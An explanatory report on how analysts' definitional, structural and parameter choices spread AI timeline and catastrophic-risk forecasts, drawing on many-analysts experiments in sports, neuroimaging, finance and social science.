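# How much analyst choices drive the divergence in AI risk and timeline estimates

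## Analyst choices and the spread of AI forecasts

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Risk estimates are probabilities that such systems will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Researchers, professional forecasters and AI company staff publish both, and their figures differ widely. Some of the spread reflects different beliefs about AI, but some may come from the many small decisions that anyone has to make when turning evidence into a number.

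### The present spread

The early dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. This milestone is reached roughly when an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update gives a 35 to 65% chance that a stronger milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, will be reached before 2028.

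The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, based on a survey in April and May. The median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, and the median superforecaster's (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) was 2047. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both medians assume that AGI comes before 2100, which the median panelist thought 80% likely.

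*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites an even later forecast from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Risk estimates also vary widely. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the field of existential risk answered a survey before a summit. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

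Several of these estimates are based on different questions. Lifland and colleagues forecast the automation of one kind of work inside AI companies, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered every desk job in the economy, with a price ceiling and no such assumption about slowdowns. The panelists also forecast when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would arrive. On the risk side, the summit question named no cause, so the 25% includes risks such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. The researchers were asked about AI, without the 2100 deadline.

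The choice of milestone can change a forecast substantially. In the 2023 survey, the same body of researchers gave medians 69 years apart for two events that sound nearly alike, though Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But a harder milestone does not always get a later date. The summit respondents also dated AGI, which they took to mean AI able to automate more than 90% of all roles in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. That looks harder than the panel's milestone, which covers only non-physical work, and several respondents said that physical jobs had pushed their dates back. Yet their median was 2033, seventeen years earlier than that of the panel's experts. Other parts of the definitions may explain the difference, since the panel's covers every non-physical occupation and the summit's only 90% of roles. It seems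 more likely that the organisers of the two surveys asked different sorts of people.

### What counts as an analyst choice

An analyst choice is a decision in an analysis that another competent person could reasonably have made differently. The November forecast contains a small example. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra speed implies that AI multiplied the rate of progress by 1.8, while taking 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. Both calculations are defensible and the difference hardly matters here, but a full forecast contains dozens of such decisions, some with much larger effects.

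Forecasts can also differ because of sampling error, which comes from chance in which people or systems end up in the data rather than from anyone's choices. It shrinks as the data grow. The 59 summit answers on risk had a mean of 34% and a standard deviation of 24 points, which gives a standard error of about 3 points (24 divided by the square root of 59). The mean for another 59 similar people would probably be within 6 points of that one. Sampling error therefore cannot explain why one respondent said 5% and another 95%. The choice of whom to invite can also affect the results, and a larger sample does not remove that effect.

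An error, such as a coding bug, is a decision that an analyst would withdraw once someone pointed it out. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched its expert panel, found an error concerning the framing of a survey question, and the institute revised both the post and the underlying report. Errors can change results substantially, but they don't show how much careful analysts can legitimately disagree.

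Disagreement over facts is harder to fence off. Two forecasters may hold different numbers because one of them has seen something that the other has not. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November every one of the authors thought 2027 likely, and they name METR's report as the biggest single reason. A comparison of the November forecast with the institute's spring panel therefore mixes differences of judgement with half a year of news. Even a single quarter can matter. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a milestone called Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. (Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding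 AI.)

Later data can also settle a question that was a matter of judgment when the analyst made a choice about it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looks back on forecasts made in 2025. AI capabilities had been improving faster since 2024, and nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a pace between the new trend and the old one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and many of the forecasts were too slow. Todd also admits misreading benchmark scores, because when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd calls both of these mistakes, but only the misreading is an error in the sense just given. Forecasting a pace between the two trends was reasonable, though it turned out wrong, and a competent colleague with the same data could have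 made the same choice or a different one.

### Definitional, structural and parameter choices

Analyst choices come in three types, according to the part of the analysis that they change. A definitional choice, which may not be deliberate, settles what the forecaster is estimating. Until August 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project had not settled whether their dates were for the world as they expected it to go, including any regulation that slows AI down, or for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, while some members explicitly assumed there would be none. Two of their medians from that period may therefore have been estimates of different things. They have since agreed to forecast the world without slowdowns.

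Structural choices are choices about the form of a model. The most consequential one in AI forecasting is whether to assume that time horizons grow exponentially or superexponentially. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In May 2026, METR put the 80% time horizon of Mythos, an Anthropic model then in preview, at 3 hours and 6 minutes on software tasks. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time, or less added input, than the one before.

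Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth can fit past data about equally well yet give forecasts that differ by years. In an invented example, the time horizon starts at three hours and the first doubling takes six months. If every later doubling also takes six months, growth is exponential, and ten doublings take five years and bring the horizon to about 3,000 hours, roughly a year and a half of full-time work. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the same ten doublings take 39 months. Twenty doublings take 53 months rather than ten years, and the horizon passes every finite length before month 60. Yet over the first three doublings the two curves are less than two months apart, a gap that would be hard to detect with a handful of noisy measurements.

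Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people "strongly disagree" about how superexponential the time-horizon trend should be, and that this disagreement can produce "vastly different predictions". They add that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

A parameter choice fixes the value or range of a number inside a model whose form is already settled. Partly to escape the trouble with time horizons, the same team now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, which makes the date depend on three numbers:

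months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20 for Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the formula gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, and changing only that input moves the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo also regards 1.04 as something like a lower bound on current uplift. With that value and the original five-month doubling time, the same formula gives spring 2030.

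### How forecasters arrive at a number

Analysts can forecast AI progress by fitting a curve to past measurements of some quantity and extending it to a value that represents the milestone. This method is appealing because anyone can check the data, but the curve still depends on what was measured. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), the 50% time horizon now seems to be about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's set of tasks. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, it seems two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Twenty times is more than four doublings, so if a doubling took six months, the choice of tasks alone would make a difference of over two years of progress.

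Other forecasters simulate the inputs to AI progress: computer chips, the money to buy them, human researchers and better algorithms. Many such models rest on effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a company trains with four times as much computation, and its new algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises eightfold. The AI Futures Project notes that effective compute has no definition until the modeller picks a measure of capability, which determines what counts as "the same result". The modeller then writes equations for how the inputs grow, how effective compute turns into ability, and how able systems speed up further research. Because most of the numbers are uncertain, modellers usually draw them from ranges, run the simulation many times and report the spread of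 dates. The AI Futures Project's own simulation, the AI Futures Model, works this way. Simulation can capture feedback that a fitted curve leaves out, but it requires the modeller to make many more choices.

The remaining method is to ask people, through surveys, standing panels or prediction markets. It is the only one of the three that carries over easily to catastrophic risk, since there is no series of past AI catastrophes to extrapolate. Analysts still affect the results, even though the respondents supply the numbers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents to the big surveys of AI researchers gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities each. To produce a headline date, an analyst has to fit a continuous probability distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and both steps require judgement.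 The respondents have also made choices, which readers mostly can't see. A panelist may have extrapolated a trend, consulted somebody's simulation or gone with a hunch.

### The question

The November forecast gives a first idea of how much the choice of method can matter when much else stays fixed. In a single post, one team used several methods to estimate when the same milestone would arrive. Its simulation, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gave a median of February 2027, three months after the forecast. Extrapolating the uplift that employees report gave mid-2028, well over a year later. The methods draw on partly different measurements, so analyst choice does not explain the whole gap. The gap is also far smaller than the two decades between this team's estimates and those of the institute's panel.

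Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions drive some but not all of the disagreement about AGI. They write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. They synthesised published forecasts rather than running an experiment, and their conclusion leaves the share due to definitions almost entirely open. Estimating it would mean having all forecasters use the same definition, dataset and model form, then measuring how much disagreement remained. Researchers in other fields have run roughly this kind of experiment, giving many independent teams the same data and the same question, and the teams' answers have often differed widely.

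## What happens when many teams analyse the same data

In a many-analysts experiment, independent teams answer the same question with the same data. The organisers supply the dataset and a question or claim to test, and they recruit analysts, usually through an open call. Each team decides which cases to leave out, how to measure the concepts in the question, which other variables to adjust for and what statistical model to fit. It then reports an estimate and a conclusion, and the organisers convert the teams' estimates into a common unit to compare them.

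Sampling error can't explain the differences between teams, because they all have the same sample. The differences must come from analyst choices, errors such as coding bugs, or different interpretations of the question. Organisers try to catch errors by asking analysts or outside reviewers to judge the methods. Differences in interpretation have proved harder to deal with, and they are the basis of the main objection to these experiments.

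### Football, brain scans and financial markets

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Two raters had coded the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams first worked alone, then commented on each other's methods without seeing results, and could revise their analyses afterwards. Their final models used 21 combinations of control variables (other characteristics, such as a player's position or height, that a model holds constant).

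The organisers compared the results as odds ratios. The median was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for a player with very dark skin than for one with very light skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect (one unlikely to appear by chance if there were no real effect), nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative one.

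That range makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The middle half of the estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39, and the two largest were also the least precise. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 78.66. A team chosen at random would probably have produced an estimate near 1.3, but there was a 31% chance that it would have found no significant effect.

Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the variation in results. Silberzahn and colleagues found about as much dispersion among the nine teams with the most statistical expertise as among the other twenty. The analysts' initial beliefs about referees and peer ratings of their methods didn't account for the variation either.

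Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in which seventy teams analysed data from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that the teams received raw scans of 108 people making decisions under risk, with an optional preprocessed version. Each team answered nine yes/no questions, each about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity related to some feature of the task. No two teams chose the same workflow. According to a commentary called *The Failure of Blobology*, the share of teams that answered yes ranged from about 6% to 84% across the questions. On five of the nine, it was between 22% and 37%, so a large minority contradicted the rest.

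The teams also submitted the whole-brain statistical maps behind their answers, and teams with highly correlated maps still gave different answers. When the organisers pooled the maps, they found a significant consensus about which regions were active. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to have arisen late in the analysis, when each team had to decide how strong a signal must be to count and where a brain region ends. Agreement also depends on what the organisers ask. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, an experiment with 38 teams and a different brain-imaging method, at least 80% of the teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

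*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) measured how large the spread between teams is compared with the uncertainty that researchers already report, which neither earlier experiment shows. In the study, 164 teams of finance researchers received 17 years of trading data on EuroStoxx 50 index futures and six hypotheses to test about market trends. The first was that market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk, had not changed over time. Each team had to choose a measure of efficiency, how often to sample prices and what to treat as an outlier, and then estimate the average annual percentage change in efficiency.

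The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year. The interquartile range, which is the distance between the top and bottom of the middle half of the estimates, was 6.7 percentage points. Menkveld and colleagues call this the nonstandard error. An ordinary standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the same team repeated the same analysis on fresh samples, and here its median was 2.5 points. To compare the two, they used the fact that the middle half of a bell curve spans 1.35 standard errors:

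1.35 × 2.5 = 3.4 points from sampling, against 6.7 points between teams

The choice of team therefore mattered about twice as much as sampling error, but the teams' published standard errors reflected only sampling error. The middle 80% of estimates spanned 27.3 points, compared with about 13 for a normal distribution with the same interquartile range, so a minority of teams must have been very far from the rest.

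Unlike the football experiment, this one found that higher-quality analyses agreed more closely. The nonstandard error was a third smaller for a one-standard-deviation rise in reviewers' ratings, and a quarter smaller for the same rise in how well others could reproduce a team's results. The quality of the team made almost no difference. Feedback from reviewers also brought the estimates closer together. Some of the original spread was probably due to sloppiness that reviewers could spot, rather than reasonable disagreement. Participants underestimated how much their results would differ.

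### One hundred published claims

The organisers of all these experiments chose their own questions, and they may have chosen ones on which they expected analysts to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) addressed this by using 100 studies from a stratified random sample of articles published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to economics and psychology. Each study supplied one claim that an effect exists and has a particular direction. At least five people reanalysed the data behind each claim, making 504 reanalyses by 457 analysts. None had written the original study, but all could read it.

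Each reanalyst did two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In the second, they had to produce one statistical result to compare with one in the original article. Where the article contained several results for the same claim, the organisers specified details such as which cases to exclude, so that everyone tried to reproduce the same one. Reanalysts could choose their own statistical method.

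To compare the numbers, Aczel and colleagues converted them to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups in units of the ordinary variation between individuals:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation within the groups

Suppose pupils taught by one method score 75 on average, pupils taught by another score 72, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15. Then d is 3/15, or 0.2. Because the units cancel, researchers can use d to compare differences in exam marks, incomes and reaction times.

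Before collecting the results, the organisers decided to count two estimates as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. Of the 396 reanalyses they could compare with the original result, 34% matched it by this standard, and 57% were within 0.20. All of a study's reanalyses were within 0.05 of the original result in only 5 of 95 studies, and within 0.20 in 23% of them.

The narrow band is a strict test. It allows a deviation of about 12% of the median original effect, which was 0.43. This is small compared with sampling error. For a study that compares two equal groups with 400 people in total, the standard error of d is roughly 2/√400, or 0.10, which is twice the permitted deviation. A reanalysis could therefore fall outside the band and still differ from the original result by less than the result from a second sample of the same size typically would. However, the wide band allows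 a deviation of nearly half the median effect, and 43% of the reanalyses fell outside it.

The conclusions agreed much more often. In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the original study's conclusion that the data supported the claim. In 24%, the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% (11 reanalyses), an effect in the opposite direction.

The figures by study are less comforting for a reader who wants to know whether a given claim is safe. All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half of them did for 80. If each of five analysts had a 74% chance of agreeing on every claim, all five would have agreed with the original conclusion for about 22 claims (0.74⁵). The actual figure of 34 is higher, which suggests that the disagreement was concentrated in some of the studies.

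Aczel and colleagues found that 44% of the reanalyses of experiments, where researchers control who receives which treatment, fell inside the narrow band, against 28% for observational studies. Agreement on conclusions was also 13 points higher for experiments. They suggest that an experiment leaves analysts fewer variables to make decisions about. Sample size made no visible difference, as one would expect if the spread comes from analysts' choices. Analysts' ratings of their own statistical expertise made no visible difference either.

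The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects than the original analyses, with a mean d of 0.49 against 0.73. Aczel and colleagues could not tell whether original authors lean towards analyses that give large effects or reanalysts lean towards ones that give small effects. But every claim they selected had a statistically significant original result, and if authors more readily publish significant results, a set of such claims will contain too many large effects.

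These figures could overstate or understate the effect of analyst choices. The organisers left out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose published result they could not reproduce, which probably removed some of the most fragile ones. Reading the original paper may have drawn reanalysts towards its method, though some may have wanted to find something new. The peer evaluators read descriptions of the methods and results but did not check how each analyst had turned the method into code, so part of the spread may come from errors.

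### Why the numbers scatter more than the conclusions

The gap between 34% and 74% arises mostly because conclusions are coarser than estimates. An estimate can take any value, while a conclusion in this experiment could only be the claimed effect, no clear effect, or the reverse. If the original d was 0.43 and a reanalyst gets 0.30, the estimate is almost a third smaller, but in a reasonably large sample both analysts will say that the effect exists. The conclusion changes only if the estimate crosses the threshold for evidence. The gap appeared even though the organisers' instructions had removed some choices from the task that produced the estimates and none from the task that produced the conclusions.

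The conversion to Cohen's d probably added some scatter of its own. Many analysts reported a test statistic instead of two means. For two equal groups with N people in total, the usual conversion from a t statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) is

d ≈ 2t / √N

Adding a control variable that explains some of the random variation in the outcome reduces the standard error and so increases t. The d converted from that t also increases, even if the estimated difference between the groups is unchanged. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that such conversions rest on assumptions that may fail for some analyses.

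Teams' conclusions can also vary more than their estimates when the effect is close to the threshold for significance. Two of the football teams reported the same odds ratio, 1.28. One team's result was significant because its confidence interval, 1.04 to 1.57, excluded 1, the value for no effect. The other's was not, because its interval ran from 0.77 to 2.13. Much the same happened with the brain-imaging teams that produced similar maps but gave opposite answers. A yes/no summary therefore exaggerates disagreement about weak effects, although it hides disagreement about strong ones.

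### The objection that the question was vague

In 2021, the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl objected that the teams analysing the football data had answered different questions. The organisers had asked whether dark-skinned players are more likely to receive red cards, and Auspurg and Brüderl found at least four interpretations of that question in the teams' reports.

Taken literally, the question asks for the raw difference in red cards between the two groups, and an analyst should include no control variables. But it can also be a question about discrimination, in which case the analyst needs to compare players who are alike in everything relevant except skin tone. In simplified form the two models are:

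red card = α + β × skin tone + error

red card = α* + β* × skin tone + γ × controls + error

The quantities β and β* differ whenever a control variable is correlated with skin tone and also affects red cards. For example, if dark-skinned players played in defence more often and defenders received more red cards, β would include the effect of position and β* would not. This difference is not an estimation error.

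A third group of teams tried to predict red cards as well as possible and then checked whether skin tone was among the useful predictors. This approach favours variables such as goals scored, which improve the prediction but distort the estimated effect of skin tone, because a player who has been sent off can't score. The remaining teams explored the data, and some deliberately used unorthodox techniques to add to the pool of findings.

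Auspurg and Brüderl then picked the discrimination question and reanalysed the data themselves. They used a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of a listed set of defensible choices and reports all the results. Age, height and weight could each be left out, entered as a straight line or entered as a curve. Position could be left out or have 5 or 12 categories. The model could include the player's club, the league's country or neither, and it could include or leave out the proportion of matches won. These choices gave 486 models. All of them produced an odds ratio above 1, with a median of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with a standard deviation of 0.45 among the 29 teams. A separate multiverse analysis by Young and Stewart (2021), with many more model forms, produced a very similar distribution.

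The fall from 0.45 to 0.06 comes in several steps, and clearer questions account for only some of them. The second row below is calculated from the teams' published estimates.

| Estimates | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 teams | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| 27 teams, without the two largest estimates | 1.31 | 0.18 |
| 10 teams that clearly studied discrimination | 1.33 | 0.10 |
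| 486 models in the multiverse analysis | 1.28 | 0.06 |

Most of the fall in spread comes from removing two teams. They may have been exploring, as Auspurg and Brüderl suspect of the outliers, or they may have fitted poor models. The step from 27 teams to 10 is the best evidence for the objection, since these were real teams making their own choices. About a third of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) remains. Ten estimates give only a rough figure, though, and teams that stated their question clearly may have been more careful in other ways. In the last step, Auspurg and Brüderl alone, rather than the many teams, decided which options were reasonable. They ran every model on data they had prepared once, so their multiverse leaves out variation from data preparation.

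The multiverse analysis also weakens the objection. Its simplest model has no controls, so it addresses the literal question rather than the one about discrimination, yet its estimate falls within the same narrow range as the others. In these data, at least, the two most natural readings of the question give similar answers, so confusion between them can't have caused much of the spread. If differences in interpretation did cause it, the predictive and exploratory readings were mainly responsible.

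A precise question did not improve agreement about statistical significance either. Of the 486 models, 68% gave a significant effect, compared with 69% of the original teams. The estimates were closer together, but they were still near the significance threshold, so small differences still determined which ones were significant.

### What remains when the question is precise

One reply to Auspurg and Brüderl is that published articles often leave the quantity of interest unclear, so an experiment with a vague question may give a fair picture of research as it is. Auspurg and Brüderl partly accept this, but point out that in real articles researchers at least say whether they are describing, explaining or exploring, and that peer review would have stopped some of the stranger analyses. It is also unclear which reading of the question Silberzahn and colleagues, who organised the football study,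 wanted. They introduced the question with a discussion of prejudice, but wrote that their data could not identify causal relations.

Deciding how to read the question is a choice of definition, like a forecaster's decision about which milestone counts as advanced AI, and competent people can make it differently. The objection therefore attributes part of the spread to disagreement about what the question means rather than about the answer, but the spread remains. An organiser can remove that part by writing a better question, whereas disagreement about the answer will persist however carefully the question is worded.

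Aczel and colleagues took several steps that bear on the objection. They dropped articles whose claims were too ambiguous to match to a single statistical test, stated the direction of each effect, and let every reanalyst read the original paper, partly so that nobody would mistake the hypothesis. For the comparison of numbers, they added the instructions described above, but two thirds of the estimates still fell outside the narrow band. However, they phrased the claims in concepts rather than statistics, so analysts still had to decide how to measure those concepts. They regard ambiguity as a plausible contributor to the divergence but say they could not test its role in a controlled way.

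In the finance experiment, the same teams tested hypotheses about market efficiency, an abstract idea that researchers measure in many ways, and about market share, which involves far fewer decisions. Menkveld and colleagues found a smaller spread for more precise hypotheses like the one about market share, but the spread was still of similar magnitude, and for all six hypotheses they could reject the idea that the teams' methods made no difference. That fits the football data reasonably well. A precise question removes a good part of the spread, perhaps more than half in the football case if the two outliers are excluded, but what remains is too large to ignore.

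In *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science* (2024), Auspurg and Brüderl discuss how to improve many-analyst studies. According to *New Publication*, a summary from their group, Quantitative Social Research, they want organisers to define the kind of uncertainty under study, follow established research procedures, and double-check all data processing and analysis. They also see an advantage over multiverse analysis, in which one or two authors decide which choices are defensible. In *One data set, many analysts* (2023), Kummerfeld and Jones likewise attribute part of the variability in results to pitfalls that analysts can avoid.

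Even so, close agreement would not prove that the analysts were right. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that a variable missing from the football data could make the effect insignificant if it had a small to modest relationship with both skin tone and red cards. One candidate is the exact number of minutes each player spent on the pitch. None of the 486 models included it, so they could all share the same error.

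These experiments also measure the size of the spread better than they identify its sources. The teams differed in dozens of ways at once, and Silberzahn and colleagues found only modest patterns by type of model. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Auer and colleagues, 2022) emphasises the conscious and unconscious decisions researchers make during an analysis, because most discussions of reliability had focused on systematic biases.

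## Experiments that trace disagreement to particular decisions

There are two main ways to find out which decisions make analysts' results differ. Organisers can record what every team did and look for decisions associated with high or low estimates. This can cover more than a hundred decisions at once, but it doesn't show whether any of them caused the difference. Organisers can also repeat the task with one choice taken away from the analysts and check whether the estimates move closer together. This shows the effect of the restriction, but all the analysts have to take part in another round for each restriction tested. AI agents can now do this kind of analysis too, cheaply enough that researchers can change one thing and rerun the whole experiment.

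### Recording every decision

Breznau and colleagues used the first method. They asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams received data from an international survey that asked people in 31 countries about the government's role in providing such policies, in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. They also received data on immigrants' share of the population (the stock) and the net change in the stock (the flow). Each team first reproduced the results of a well-known study and then designed its own test.

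Most teams reported a dozen models or more, because they ran one for each combination of survey question and immigration measure. The 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams gave a separate verdict for each immigration measure, which brought the total to 89 verdicts. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23 and concluded in 12 that the data could not test it.

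The organisers then identified 166 decisions in the models, from the choice of survey question to the treatment of countries. They kept the 107 that at least three teams had made. This list also included characteristics of the teams, such as their software and prior beliefs. The organisers used regressions to check how much of the variance in the estimates these factors explained. Features of the research design explained 2.6% and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. In total, 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained.

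That figure includes differences between models run by the same team. The variance between teams is more relevant to why analysts disagree with each other, and 82.4% of it remained unexplained.

### Why the decisions explained so little

The teams started from the same data, so in principle their decisions explain all the differences in their results. The unexplained 95% therefore reflects how poorly the list of decisions and the regression captured what the teams had done, not randomness in the results.

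Decisions can matter in combination. Suppose the stock measure gives an estimate of +0.1 and the flow measure −0.1 when all countries are pooled, and that comparing each country only with its own past reverses the signs. Neither decision changes the estimate on average, so a regression that considers them separately will explain none of the variance, even though together they determine the result completely.

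Breznau and colleagues looked for such interactions among 2,637 usable pairs of decisions. Because they had only 87 team-level cases, they could include no more than seven pairs in a regression at once. They ran about a million regressions and found no pair that improved on their main model. However, a search like that can easily miss effects that are spread over many pairs or involve three decisions together.

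In their own simulation, they generated 2,304 models by computer, so they knew every decision behind each one, yet 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variance. Most of the rest presumably came from interactions between the decisions.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents reanalyse the same data, producing 4,392 different analyses of the immigration question that passed a methodological review. They then trained a classifier, which can take combinations of choices into account, to predict from an analysis's recorded choices whether its estimate would be positive or negative. Given one analysis of each kind, it would rate the positive one as more likely to be positive 92% of the time. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Using the stock of immigrants favoured negative estimates and using the flow favoured positive ones,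 though no single choice determined the sign. The task was easier than the one Breznau and colleagues attempted, because it ignored the size of the estimates and the classifier could learn from thousands of analyses by similar agents. Still, the result suggests that ordinary, recordable choices account for much of what looked like hidden variation.

Coarse coding of the decisions probably contributed as well. The regression had to leave out the 59 decisions that only one or two teams had made, and unusual decisions are the most likely source of unusual estimates. Mistakes may also have contributed. The organisers checked each team's code, and some results changed after they reported coding mistakes or differences between the model a team had described and the one it had run. But code can reproduce a team's published number exactly and still contain a mistake.

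Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, offered a different explanation, objecting that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. The six survey questions covered separate matters, including jobs, pensions and housing, and immigration might affect support for each differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, replied that they had wanted to imitate a common situation, in which a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. The objection is fair, but it can't easily explain the 95%. The survey question and the immigration measure were both among the coded decisions, so if they had mattered much on their own, the regression would have attributed a large share of the variation to them.

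### Whether prior beliefs steer the choices

Breznau and colleagues found no sign that analysts made choices that favored the answer they already believed. Neither the teams' attitudes to immigration, nor their belief in the hypothesis, nor their expertise predicted their estimates.

Breznau, one of the organisers, later changed his mind. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau argue that the original regression could not have detected an effect of ideology because it included both the teams' attitudes and their modelling decisions. If researchers who want tougher immigration laws tend to choose the stock measure, and the stock measure gives negative estimates, then a regression that holds the measure constant will find no effect of attitudes, because attitudes affect the estimates through the choice of measure.

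When the regression left out the modelling decisions, pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects than anti-immigration teams, by 0.085 on the standardised scale of the estimates. That gap is equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of all results to the 63rd. Combinations of five design decisions accounted for about two thirds of it. The raw gap was 0.033, and it grew to 0.085 only after adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines.

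Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute that adjustment in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They report that the coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Each of these teams had a discipline category to itself, so adjusting for discipline removed its influence on the result. When they changed the coding, the effect was no longer significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about their comment, they ran 84 models and the effect was indistinguishable from zero in all but three, which were the original preferred model and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) and point out that they had acknowledged the small sample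 from the start.

Auspurg and Brüderl call the coding an error, but its authors have not withdrawn it. For now it is a contested analyst choice, and the finding about ideology depends on it. An effect in three of 84 models is weak evidence that beliefs influenced these teams. But the data can't rule out a sizeable effect, since few of the teams were anti-immigration.

### Removing one freedom at a time

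*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025) used the second method. Its 146 teams estimated how much eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed the probability that a Mexican-born person worked full time. DACA is a US programme that since 2012 has let some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children work legally. Every team used data from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of US households, and did the task three times.

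In the first round, the organisers explained the programme's eligibility rules and otherwise left the analysis to the teams. In the second, they specified who belonged in the treated and comparison groups, and told the teams to compare how full-time work changed in each group after DACA began. The third round kept this design, but the organisers supplied a cleaned dataset with the two groups already marked.

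| | Round 1: free choice | Round 2: fixed design | Round 3: fixed design, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range, precise estimates weighted more (points) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range, unweighted (points) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation, unweighted (points) | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median estimate, unweighted (points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Median sample size | 179,960 | 25,414 | 17,382 |

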